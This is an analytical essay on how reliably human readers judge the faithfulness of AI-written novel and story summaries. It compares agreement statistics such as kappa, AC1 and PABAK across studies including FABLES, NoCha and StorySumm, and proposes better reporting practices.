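*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) presents HAMLET, a system in which models answer questions about 16 novels by writing short summaries. The paper reports over 90% agreement between GPT-4o's labels and those that three experts settled on after discussing their differences. This figure doesn't measure how often the experts agreed with each other before the discussion.

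HAMLET measured agreement among crowd workers. Three workers labelled each item, using only the 4,000-token passage on which the question was based. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that corrects for chance differently from kappa, was 0.47 when they judged whether the passage supported a sentence and 0.53 when they judged whether a summary contained a particular fact.

With two labels, chance agreement in AC1 cannot exceed 0.5, so an AC1 of 0.47 means that pairs of workers agreed on at most about 74% of the sentences. That is well below the 91% in FABLES, even though the workers had far less text to search. The majority label among the three workers matched the experts' label on only 68% of the sentences.

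The FABLES readers may have labeled more consistently partly because they knew the whole book, but the workers also differed from them in other ways. The workers came from a general crowdsourcing site, judged whole sentences rather than separate claims, and may have worked quickly. The comparison can't separate these effects.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Books | Items | Judgment | Share false | Agreement |
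|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES, Kim and colleagues | 2 | 115 claims | Faithfulness, originally four labels | Not reported for these claims; in all of FABLES, 8%, or 21% with partial support | 91.3%; kappa 0.621 |
| NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues | 6 | 152 claims (or 128) | True or false | 50% | 97.4% (or 96.9%); alpha 0.960 reported, 0.948 recalculated |
| Wu and colleagues | 40 | Model summaries, compared with each other | Which is better | Does not apply | Nearly 80%; no coefficient |
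| *LongNovel* | Stretches of novels; number not reported | 204 summaries | Contains errors or not | 50% | 0.902, probably kappa |
| HAMLET, crowd workers | Passages from 16 novels | 600 sentences | Supported by the passage or not | Not reported | AC1 0.47 |

FABLES is the only study in the table where people who had read the whole book judged individual claims from ordinary AI summaries. It is therefore the best guide to how reliable such judgments are, although it covers only two books. NoCha's figures are much higher, but its task differs in several ways.

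The most important difference is probably who wrote the claims. Karpinska and colleagues told readers to write claims that were indisputably true or false, then removed or revised any that seemed subjective. GPT-4 extracted the claims for FABLES without such an instruction. One claim was that Forest, a character in *Divine Rivals*, is torn between protecting his sister Iris and confronting his past actions. The reader rejected it because Forest did not seem to make any real effort to confront his past. Another reader could easily disagree, so NoCha's rules would have excluded the claim.

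NoCha's rules also remove the most common difficulty in FABLES, where readers labeled 13% of claims "partial support". In NoCha, a claim with one wrong detail counts as false. Most of the new readers had written such claims themselves, so they knew what kind of error to look for.

The balance of labels also affects kappa. Half of NoCha's claims are false, so chance agreement is about 0.5, compared with about 0.77 in the FABLES subset. With chance agreement of 0.5, the raw agreement of 91.3% in FABLES would have given a kappa of 0.83. With chance agreement of 0.77, the raw agreement of 97.4% in NoCha would have given about 0.89. Balance explains part of the gap between the kappas, but NoCha's would still be higher if chance agreement were the same in both.

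These calculations assume that raw agreement would stay the same, which is doubtful. If more of the claims in FABLES had been false, the readers might have disagreed more often.

Errors can be easier to find when annotators see a flawed summary alongside a sound one. In LongNovel, a flawed summary of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* says that a wife persuades her husband to provide generously for his sisters, while the sound version says she persuades him to give them nothing. An annotator who sees both knows which passage to look up. The flawed summary also replaces Edward Ferrars with his brother Robert, which someone reading only that summary might miss.

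A reader who knows that exactly one of two claims is false can also pick the less plausible one as false without being sure about either. FABLES readers could not do this, because they judged each claim on its own and a summary might contain no errors. Karpinska and colleagues do not say whether their new readers saw the two claims of a pair next to each other, so pairing may have helped less in NoCha than in LongNovel. None of these studies had people label the same claims both singly and in pairs, which would show how much pairing helps.

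Memory may play a part too. Wu and colleagues assigned books to people who then read them for the study, whereas most readers in FABLES and NoCha had already chosen and read their books for pleasure. Kim and colleagues do not report how long before the study their readers had read the books. Because these readers worked largely from memory, some of the ten disagreements in FABLES may come from a forgotten detail, like the length of the engagement in NoCha, rather than from a different understanding of the book.

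## What does a kappa of 0.62 say about true and false labels?

Kim and colleagues call their kappa of 0.621 "substantial" agreement, a term from a scale that two statisticians drew up in 1977 while discussing medical diagnoses. The term does not show how often the two readers found the same false claims. Reconstructing the labels that may have produced the published figures gives a better idea of this.

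### Where "substantial" comes from

In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) compared two neurologists who had sorted the records of 218 patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients in Winnipeg and 48% of those in New Orleans, which gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch named each range of kappa so that they could describe such values consistently. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but offered them as benchmarks for discussing this one example.

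McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, a guide for health researchers, credits the scale to Cohen and finds it too generous. McHugh's own scale uses weaker words for nearly the same ranges:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | None |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
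| 0.81 to 0.90 | Almost perfect | Strong |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

(McHugh's boundaries between "minimal" and "strong" are 0.01 lower than the table shows.)

McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate, so FABLES passes narrowly. But one of McHugh's arguments is weak, because McHugh treats a kappa of 0.61 as 61% raw agreement, which would leave almost 40% of the data faulty. The FABLES readers had a kappa of 0.62 but disagreed on only 9% of the claims.

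Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the agreement coefficient alpha, asks for a value higher than 0.62. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-labeling program ATLAS.ti, follows him in listing 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900 as minimum values a study might choose. By this standard, the online tutorial *Inter-Coder Agreement* judges a coefficient of 0.634 too low, and FABLES, at 0.62, would also fall short. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff warns that unreliable data leave researchers uncertain about what they are analyzing.

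The 0.667 cut-off is also a convention, and no cut-off can suit every use of the labels. The gap between Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral in FABLES is 22 percentage points, wide enough that their ranking would hold despite a fair amount of disagreement between readers. Judging whether one particular claim is false requires much more reliable labels.

### The labels behind the FABLES figure

If Kim and colleagues reduced the four labels to "true" and "false" before calculating kappa, the labels for the 115 claims must have looked like this:

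| | Lenient reader: true | Lenient reader: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader: true | 95 | 1 | 96 |
| Strict reader: false | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Total | 104 | 11 | 115 |

Chance agreement is (96 × 104 + 19 × 11) / 115² = 0.7707, and kappa is (0.9130 − 0.7707) / (1 − 0.7707) = 0.621. No other two-way table with 105 matches gives this value unless "true" and "false" are swapped. That would mean the readers rejected most of the claims, which is implausible given the rest of FABLES. We cannot tell from these figures which reader was stricter.

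Agreement on "true" is 2 × 95 / (96 + 104) = 95%, but agreement on "false" is only 2 × 10 / (19 + 11) = 67%. The lenient reader agreed with 10 of the strict reader's 19 "false" labels, and the strict reader agreed with 10 of the lenient reader's 11.

In nine of the ten disagreements, therefore, the strict reader marked the claim false and the lenient reader marked it true. Working alone, the strict reader would have reported 17% of the claims as false, and the lenient reader 10%. The lenient reader may have missed nine errors, or the strict reader may have been too harsh.

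The table also shows that the raw agreement of 91.3% proves little. Someone who accepted every claim without opening either book would have agreed with the lenient reader on 104 claims, one fewer than the strict reader did, but with a kappa of 0.

If Kim and colleagues kept more than two labels, many other tables fit. Here is an invented one:

| | B: faithful | B: partial support | B: unfaithful |
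|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| A: partial support | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| A: unfaithful | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Raw agreement is again 91.3% and kappa is 0.621. But these readers almost always agree on whether something is wrong with a claim, and disagree mainly on how wrong it is. If "partial support" counts as false, their agreement on "false" is 97%, not 67%. The published figures fit both tables, so we can't tell from them whether the readers found the same errors.

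### How precise is 0.621?

If the two-way table is right, kappa would have been 0.57, only "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, had the lenient reader accepted one of the ten claims that both readers rejected. It would have been 0.71 if the lenient reader had instead rejected two more of the disputed claims.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. McHugh uses an approximate standard error:

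SE = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / N) / (1 − pₑ)

where N is the number of claims. For FABLES, this is √(0.913 × 0.087 / 115) / 0.229 ≈ 0.115. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa, from about 0.40 to 0.85. It reaches from the border between "fair" and "moderate" to "almost perfect".

Kim and colleagues used these 115 claims to support the quality of all 3,158 labels, so the 91.3% raw agreement is an estimate, with an interval of roughly 86% to 96%. McHugh sees little need for an interval around raw agreement because it is a direct measure, but that reasoning applies only if the 115 claims are the only ones of interest.

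#### Claims from the same book

The interval for kappa is wide, but it is still too narrow because the formula assumes that the 115 claims are independent. They come from only two books, and the same additional reader labelled both. Summaries of the same book by different models also repeat many plot points. A reader who has misunderstood why a character left home could disagree with the other reader every time a summary mentions it, and the formula would treat each disagreement as independent.

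A standard correction for clustered samples multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per book and ρ is the correlation between disagreements within a book. With about 57 claims per book, a correlation of just 0.02 would roughly double the variance and widen the interval for kappa to about 0.29–0.95.

Two books are far too few to estimate the true correlation, or how much agreement varies between a romance with a simple plot and a thriller with an unreliable narrator. The interval of 0.40 to 0.85 is best read as a minimum range of uncertainty.

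#### The p-value

Kim and colleagues also report p < .0001 for kappa. Such a p-value normally tests what Landis and Koch call the hypothesis of no agreement, that the readers agree only as often as chance predicts. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, but we would already strongly expect two people who had read the same novel to agree more often than chance predicts.

With 115 claims and the label totals in the two-way table, a kappa of 0.35 would also have given p < .0001, so the p-value isn't evidence that agreement was "substantial". It also doesn't account for the clustering of claims in two books.

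### Fewer false claims, lower kappa

Kappa depends on how common false claims are as well as on how well people read. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates a paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990, in which raw agreement is high but kappa is low because one label is much more common than the other. Two of the paper's tables have 85% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the two labels are about equally common, but 0.32 in the one where the raters say "yes" in almost nine cases out of ten.

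The second paradox is that kappa can rise when raters use the labels in different proportions. In two other tables with 60% raw agreement, kappa is 0.13 when both raters favour "yes" and 0.26 when one favours "yes" and the other "no". This hardly affects FABLES, where kappa would have been 0.617 instead of 0.621 if the ten disagreements in the two-way table had been split evenly.

The first paradox can produce strange results in real data. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.027. On five items all the ratings were identical, and kappa could not be calculated because chance agreement was 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa also could not be calculated for two readers who accepted every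 claim in a good summary.

#### The same readers, different summaries

To separate the effect of prevalence from the readers' ability, imagine two readers who never change. Each catches 80% of false claims and accepts 97% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. Only the share of false claims varies:

| False claims | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on "true" | Agreement on "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
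| 50% | 81% | 0.61 | 84% | 77% |
| 13% | 91% | 0.59 | 95% | 65% |
| 2% | 94% | 0.27 | 97% | 30% |

Raw agreement rises from row to row while kappa falls, slightly at first and then steeply. An example with 1,000 claims shows why. If 20 are false, each reader catches 16 of them but also rejects about 29 of the 980 true ones. Most of the claims each reader rejects are therefore true, and because the readers' mistakes are independent, the other reader seldom rejects those same true claims. If 500 are false, each reader catches 400 and wrongly rejects only 15.

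The shares of false claims in this example are realistic. In FABLES, readers labelled 11.5% of Mixtral's claims unfaithful and 2.1% of Claude 3 Opus's. If those were the true error rates, the two imaginary readers would have a kappa of 0.58 on Mixtral's summaries and 0.28 on Claude's. Only the quality of the summaries would have changed, but a researcher who compared the two values might conclude that the readers had become careless.

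The middle row is close to the two-way FABLES table, which has 91% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.62 and 67% agreement on "false". Readers who each miss a fifth of the false claims could therefore have produced the FABLES result. Other combinations of skill and error rate would also fit, so this doesn't show how good the FABLES readers were.

The readers' accuracy may also change. A better model may avoid obvious blunders and leave mostly subtle errors, which are harder to catch. If the imaginary readers caught only 60% of false claims when 2% were false, kappa would drop to 0.16. Kappa alone would not show how much of the drop came from errors being rarer and how much from their being harder to catch.

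#### Is the lower value misleading?

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, explain the effect with a bathroom scale. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for adults, whose weights range from about 50 to more than 100 kilograms. The same error would make the scale unsuitable for newborn babies, who weigh between about 1.5 and 5 kilograms. The scale is equally precise in both cases, but it distinguishes adults from one another much better than babies.

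De Vet and colleagues conclude that doctors should not use kappa to judge how much to rely on a diagnosis, because doctors want to know how likely a colleague is to agree. By analogy, kappa measures how well readers distinguish true from false claims in a given set rather than how often they make mistakes.

For book summaries, though, the low kappa in the last row of the table is a useful warning. When 2% of claims are false, about two-thirds of the claims that an imaginary reader rejects are actually true, so anyone who used that reader's "false" labels to study a model's errors would mostly be studying the reader's errors. But the low kappa doesn't show that this reader is worse than one who checked a weaker model's summaries.

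### Do other coefficients solve the problem?

Several statisticians have proposed coefficients that stay high when one label dominates. One is prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is twice the raw agreement minus one. With two labels, it equals S, which assumes that readers labeling at random would use each label equally often. PABAK is 0.83 for the two-way FABLES table.

PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so reporting both adds no information beyond reporting one. It doesn't correct for the mix of labels in the data. For the imaginary readers, PABAK rises from 0.62 to 0.87 as false claims fall from 50% to 2%.

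Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but replaces the chance agreement. With two labels, this becomes

pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average share of "false" in the two readers' labels. In the FABLES table, q is 30 / 230 = 0.13, so chance agreement is 0.227 and AC1 is (0.913 − 0.227) / (1 − 0.227) = 0.89. In kappa, chance agreement grows as one label becomes more common. In AC1 it shrinks, because Gwet assumes that raters guess less when nearly all items get the same label.

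That assumption is hard to justify for book summaries. If 95% of the labels are "true", the most likely reason is that the model wrote a good summary. That doesn't mean the readers were surer of their answers, especially about the few false claims.

Both coefficients can also look good when the readers agree on no errors at all. In one of the tables that Shankar and Bangdiwala examine, two raters agree on 90 "yes" answers, disagree on 10 and never agree on a "no". The next table compares this case with FABLES and with the two readers who label 90% of claims "true" at random:

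| Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Agreement on "false" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES, if two-way | 91% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 67% |
| No shared "no" | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Random, 90% "true" | 82% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 10% |

AC1 is the same to two decimals for two readers who agreed that ten claims were false and for two raters who never agreed on a "no". Two people who had not opened the book would score 0.78. A study of errors in summaries needs a measure that distinguishes these cases, and kappa distinguishes them far better than PABAK or AC1.

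Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. It is the sum of the squares of the two counts of agreement, divided by the sum of the products of each label's row and column totals. They prefer it because it stays close to raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other. But this makes it less useful here, because it is 0.895 both for FABLES and for the table without a shared "no".

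Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, suggest looking at the maximum attainable kappa alongside the ordinary one. In the two-way FABLES table, the strict reader rejected 19 claims and the lenient reader 11, so they had to disagree on at least eight. Given those totals, kappa could not have exceeded 0.70. Comparing this maximum with the observed 0.62 shows that most of the disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. Dividing 0.62 by 0.70 and reporting 0.89 would be a mistake, because it would ignore that difference, which changes the estimated error rate from 10% to 17%.

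#### Agreement on each label

De Vet and colleagues prefer to report agreement separately for each label. They illustrate this with invented counts modelled on a study in which two rheumatologists judged whether joint damage had progressed in 46 patients. In both of their tables the doctors agree on 38 patients, or 83%. Kappa is 0.45 in the table where progression is common and 0.63 in the one where it is less common. The separate figures show what lies behind this:

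| Share of patients with progression | Kappa | Agreement on "progression" | Agreement on "no progression" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.45 | 89% | 56% |
| 37% | 0.63 | 76% | 86% |

In the first table, a colleague is likely to agree with a doctor who sees progression, but much less likely to agree with one who sees none.

Agreement on "false" between two readers of a novel is the probability that, if we pick one of their rejections at random, the other reader also rejected that claim. It is zero when the two readers reject none of the same claims.

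Agreement on "false" still depends on prevalence, as de Vet and colleagues acknowledge. For the imaginary readers, it falls from 77% to 30% as errors become rarer. Comparing it between a good model and a bad one is therefore as risky as comparing kappas.

Agreement on "false", the rarer label, also depends on very few claims. In the two-way FABLES table, at least one reader rejected each of 20 claims, and both readers rejected 10 of them. The resulting 67% agreement on "false" has an approximate 95% interval of 46% to 82%, before accounting for the claims coming from only two books. ATLAS.ti recommends having enough data that chance alone would produce at least five agreements on each label. With these label totals, it would produce fewer than two on "false".

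### What to report beside kappa

The most useful addition is the complete table of the two readers' labels, which de Vet and colleagues also regard as the best source of information. Anyone can use it to calculate all the coefficients above, see whether one reader was stricter and try different ways of merging labels. With four labels, as in FABLES, the table has only 16 cells. Authors who merged labels before calculating kappa should say which ones and publish the unmerged table.

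The text should include raw agreement, agreement on "true" and agreement on "false", with the counts behind them. "Both readers rejected 10 of the 20 claims that either rejected" is clearer than "67%" because it shows how small the sample is. If the readers rejected almost nothing, these counts should replace kappa, which would then be undefined or very unstable.

Along with kappa, studies should also report the share of claims in the overlap subset that each reader marked false, broken down by summarizer if there are enough claims. Without it, nobody can tell whether a kappa of 0.4 in a new study means less reliable readers than in FABLES or summaries with fewer false claims. If a study tests both a strong and a weak model, kappa for all their claims combined can be much higher than kappa for the strong model alone.

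Authors should also give a confidence interval for kappa and say how many books and how many different readers they used. With enough books, they can calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole books at random, with replacement, and recalculating kappa each time, which keeps claims about the same book together. This doesn't work with two books, and showing a separate table for each book is more honest. For FABLES, two such tables would show whether the ten disagreements were spread over both novels or came mostly from one.

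## Can readers agree and be wrong, or disagree and both be right?

A table comparing two readers' labels records agreement on a claim even if both readers misread the book. It also counts a disagreement against them even if the book allows either answer. Both problems are easier to study with short stories because a researcher can reread a one-page story to see who was right.

### Errors that several readers miss

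Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, collected 32 amateur stories from the discussion site Reddit, averaging 767 words, and had language models write three summaries of each. They then searched the 96 summaries for errors in three ways:

- Annotators: three Upwork freelancers labelled every sentence and explained each error. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
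- Experts: three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole, then discussed their disagreements until they reached the same label.
- Hybrid: GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three other freelancers read the list before judging the summary.

The researchers accepted every rejection by the annotators or the experts and checked the hybrid group's rejections by hand. This gave 60 unfaithful summaries:

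| Method | Fleiss's kappa | Found | Missed | Found by this method alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.85, for sentences | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| Experts | 0.27, before discussion | 43 | 17 | 4 |
| Hybrid | 0.23 | 50 | 10 | 6 |

The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, but missed the most errors. They caught 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, which is 58%, though the paper reports two thirds. The kappas are not directly comparable, because only the annotators judged single sentences. Still, anyone who saw only the annotators' kappa would have trusted labels that missed 25 unfaithful summaries.

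Subbiah and colleagues describe some details in summaries as "obvious errors only once pointed out". In one story, a small dog hears "I'll see you tomorrow" and concludes that his name is Tomorrow. The summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow", and only the experts noticed that the dog had misunderstood. In another story, a man rejects a woman's advances and his husband calls her a Karen. The summary says that one man did both, and only the hybrid group caught the error.

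Careless readers can agree even more closely. In an early trial, groups of four people gave each summary a single label. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while Upwork freelancers passed 64% and the researchers 45%.

A summary passed if only one of the three annotators objected to a sentence, so one annotator may have objected to some of the 25 summaries counted as misses. The count of 60 excludes any error that all three groups missed. The annotators found 24 of the 43 summaries that the experts judged unfaithful, or 56%. If they found the same share of all unfaithful summaries, their 35 would imply a total of about 63. The true number is probably higher, because an error that one group misses is likely to be hard for the others to find too.

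Readers can also make the opposite mistake together and reject a true claim. StorySumm cannot show how often the annotators or experts did this, because the researchers counted all their rejections as correct. The hybrid group rejected 65 summaries, 15 of them wrongly. In one case, GPT-4 suggested that a character named Hope was not the victim of a curse because it was aimed at her father, and the freelancers accepted this, although Hope suffers under the curse too.

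Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short hotel advertisements and found no error in 32 of 60 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors. These false rejections were a worse problem for longer descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as wrong when they could not find it quickly. A reader of a novel might do the same with a detail they had forgotten, and two readers are likely to forget the same minor details.

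### From one-page stories to novels

StorySumm found that two independent readers can agree on nearly everything and still overlook the same errors. This probably holds for novels too, since StorySumm's annotators had less than a page of text in front of them, whereas the FABLES readers checked claims about novels largely from memory.

StorySumm's rate of missed errors does not carry over to FABLES. FABLES readers judged one claim at a time, which draws attention to details that are easy to skip in a paragraph. A StorySumm summary is also about a fifth as long as its story, so it can include details such as how many silver coins a man received for a gold one, while a FABLES summary is about 1/200 as long as its novel and has to concentrate on the main events. In StorySumm, the errors that every group caught tended to concern the main events, and the ones they missed tended to be small details.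 But a novel also gives readers more to forget and more characters to confuse, and StorySumm cannot show which effect is larger.

Repeating the experiment with novels would take much more work. The 32 stories total about 25,000 words, roughly a quarter of an average FABLES novel, and the experts' labelling and discussion took about ten hours. The three methods used nine people, all of whom would have to know the book.

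### Claims with more than one defensible label

Subbiah and colleagues told annotators to ignore commentary on a story's themes and removed stories too ambiguous for the researchers to agree on. FABLES kept claims about themes and characters' inner lives, so its readers had to make more judgment calls.

Kim and colleagues sorted unfaithful claims by the reasoning needed to reject them and found that 50.2% required indirect reasoning. One claim about the thriller *The Guest* was that Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The reader answered that they have no shared experiences, because Jack comes from a wealthy home and Alex does not live a sheltered life like his. This can't be found in any single sentence of the book. A second reader might count what the two go through together during the novel as shared experiences and accept the claim.

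Another 7.2% of the rejections were subjective, such as the one about whether Forest in *Divine Rivals* really tries to confront his past. How often this happened depended on what the claim was about:

| Claim about | Direct | Indirect | Subjective | Needs outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event | 46.5% | 46.5% | 3% | 4% |
| A character's thoughts or feelings | 42.3% | 50% | 7.7% | 0% |
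| A cause or motive | 30.6% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| The state of a character or relationship | 39.4% | 48.8% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| The book as a whole, such as its themes or style | 16.7% | 55.6% | 16.7% | 11.1% |

Some rows are based on few claims. The 16.7% for subjective judgments about whole books is six claims out of 36, and the 7.7% for thoughts and feelings is two out of 26.

The overall figure of 7.2% probably understates how much of the labelling was subjective. Kim and colleagues did not analyze 42 unclear rejections, the claims that a reader had accepted on a close call, or the partially supported claims. The partially supported and unverifiable claims, which they considered too subjective for their model tests, make up 15% of the dataset and probably include many of the claims that a second reader would have labelled differently.

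Some people are also stricter than others about what a text implies. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on judging whether one sentence follows from another, describes how annotators often disagree about small, plausible additions, which some accept as implied and others reject because the text does not state them. If a summary says that a character hesitates out of fear and the novel mentions only the hesitation, a reader could reasonably mark the claim as supported or unsupported.

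### Why quotations rarely settle a dispute

When two readers disagree, a third person could in principle compare the passages they quote. Kim and colleagues found that the quotations covered all of the reader's reasoning for 56.1% of the unfaithful claims and part of it for 34.7%. The quotations were irrelevant for 1.5% of the claims, and there were none for 7.7%. The paper's main text gives the first figure as 51.6%, but only 56.1% brings the total to 100%.

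Most of these gaps arose because the reader could find no relevant passage. This explains all the cases without quotations and 56% of those with partial coverage, which together make up about 27% of the claims. In 19.4% of cases, the reader objected that nothing in the book supports the claim, which no quotation can prove.

Even complete quotations often give too little context for someone who has not read the book. One reader remarked that an accurate citation for a claim about writing style "would be the whole book".

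An experiment with GPT-4-Turbo supports the same conclusion. The model's F1 score on faithful claims was 0.68 when it had only the readers' quotations, 0.78 when it had five passages found by an automatic search, and 0.93 when it had the whole book. A person might learn more from the quotations than the model did, but would lack the same context.

An adjudicator, someone who decides between conflicting labels, therefore has to read the novel. Adjudication takes little time with short texts. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), two experts reviewed the annotators' answers about each sentence in a set of meeting summaries and made the final decision. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes per example to recheck labels in fact-checking datasets. With a novel, the adjudicator has to read for many hours before settling the first dispute,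 even if there are only ten.

A cheaper option is to record the two readers' independent labels and then let them exchange reasons. This should settle disputes caused by a forgotten detail, such as the length of the engagement in NoCha. It works less well if one reader gives in because the other is more confident, and it cannot reveal a mistake that both readers made.

### The author as judge

An author might seem the ideal judge of a summary of their own work. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine skilled writers to judge summaries of 25 unpublished short stories they had written. The writers gave top marks for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude 2.1's and 8% of Llama 2's. They spent 5 to 10 minutes on the summaries of each story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes because they had to read the story first.

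The writers noticed errors that depend on hints in the text. One summary said that the narrator decided to stay at the summit, but the writer meant the line "The cold settled into me" as a sign that the narrator had died there.

But faithfulness depends on what the text supports, and an author also knows things that aren't in the text. The summary is wrong if an attentive reader could infer the death, but if only the author could know about it, the summary departs from the author's plan and not from the text. Authors have trouble telling these cases apart because they already know the plan when they read the story. Another reader could have checked which case applied, but each story had only one judge.

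Unreliable narrators make the question harder. In another of the stories, a narrator says he wants a "small, normal life" and that a girl he has met is just like him, but adds that she loves traveling. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life. Subbiah and colleagues count this as an error because the reader is not supposed to trust the narrator. A reader who took "supported by the story" to mean "stated by the narrator" could reasonably accept GPT-4's claim.

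The author's authority is weakest on themes. One writer praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". If that analysis was sound, a summary can be right about something the author never had in mind. *KRISTEVA* (2025), a test of literary interpretation based on students' essays, assumes that interpretations can be more or less reasonable but not objectively correct. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of story retelling, annotators often reached different but valid readings of the same text, for instance about whether a story begins in a stable situation or in the middle of a disruption.

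A book's author should be able to settle nearly every dispute about who did what in the story, unless they are remembering an earlier draft. But their view of what the story means is only one well-informed interpretation among others.

### Resolving disagreement or keeping it

Many researchers treat disagreement between readers as a sign of a mistake to find and correct. Others think it contains information about the text or its readers that a single label would leave out.

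Seo and colleagues give good evidence that human labels can be wrong. They had four language models label 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, and rechecked the 344 examples in which a model had contradicted the human label and given reasons that passed an automatic check. The human label was wrong in 117 of these, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a specialized fact-checking model fell from second place to fifth in their ranking.

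The rechecking also shows that disagreement is a poor test of ambiguity. Two researchers examined every example and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. They had to go through 171 again to separate their own mistakes from real ambiguity.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed errors in summaries labelled faithful, which also supports this view. In one collection, all five of their models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries with that label.

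The argument for keeping disagreement is that some texts support more than one answer. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduces the term "human label variation" for disagreement that comes from subjectivity or from several plausible answers, and argues against discarding it. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) applies a similar argument to literature. If one reader finds a passage fearful and another finds it anticipatory, both may be right, and a majority vote would hide what makes the passage interesting.

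*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* applies this idea to summaries by recording a label for each plausible reading of a sentence. In one summary, a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Fewer than 1% of the 2,044 sentences were ambiguous, while about 9% needed outside knowledge. The sources were short passages, many of them news. Novels probably produce more ambiguity.

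Keeping doubtful cases in a dataset can also keep annotators' mistakes in it. *FaithBench* (2024), another collection of labelled summaries, has a "questionable" label for cases on which people may differ and a "benign" label for unsupported additions that readers would accept. Agreement on both labels was low. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* re-examines a sentence saying that a golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one. Two of FaithBench's four annotators had called it questionable and one had called it benign, but it is wrong, because the record was for five holes-in-one by all the players that day.

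With enough annotators, researchers can look for patterns in the disagreements. Schmidtová and colleagues had at least 19 usable judgments for each hotel advertisement in one of their experiments, and they recorded what share of people saw an error rather than recording a majority label. For *ARGUS* (2026), seven annotators decided whether online comments told a story. The researchers sorted the annotators into two groups by how often they agreed with each other, and Fleiss's kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. Grouping people by agreement inevitably causes some of that rise. The researchers also ranked the annotators by strictness and concluded that the differences were stable.

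Two readers are too few for this, although lopsided disputes, as in the two-way FABLES table, can hint at different standards.

### Matching the treatment to the claim

Neither approach suits every claim in a book summary. A study can choose according to the type of dispute:

| Dispute about | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| An event, place or number | Is the party at Victor's house or Helen's? | Find the passage and correct the wrong label |
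| A claim with several facts | Is the ex-boyfriend a suspect, and for the stated reason? | Split the claim and label each part |
| A fact from outside the book | Is *Wildfire* the second in its series? | Set a rule before labelling begins |
| An inference about characters | Do Alex and Jack bond over shared experiences? | Have the readers exchange reasons, and keep both labels if they still differ |
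| A feeling or theme | Does Juniper in *Yellowface* admire Athena? | Keep both labels and the reasons |

Disputes about outside facts often arise because readers are answering different questions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) notes that the same label can mean either "not supported by the source" or "false". Automatic labels based on the first meaning wrongly flagged 52.9% of a set of answers as false. The figure fell to 23.2% after the researchers removed extra details from the answers. If the instructions for a book study specify which question to answer, neither reader has to be overruled later.

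The fourth and fifth rows can overlap, since a novel may state a character's feelings outright. If the novel says that Juniper admires Athena, a reader who denies it is wrong. Readers should therefore look for a decisive passage before anyone calls a claim open to interpretation.

Researchers should also recheck some of the claims that both readers accepted. Reviewing only disagreements would miss errors like the dog's name, which the StorySumm annotators accepted.

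A study that keeps both readers' labels can still report its error rate as a range. In the two-way FABLES table, the range would run from 9%, for claims that both readers rejected, to 17%, for claims that at least one rejected. Settling the factual disputes would narrow that range, and the remaining width would show how much the result depends on interpretation.

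## Why do most studies have only one reader per book?

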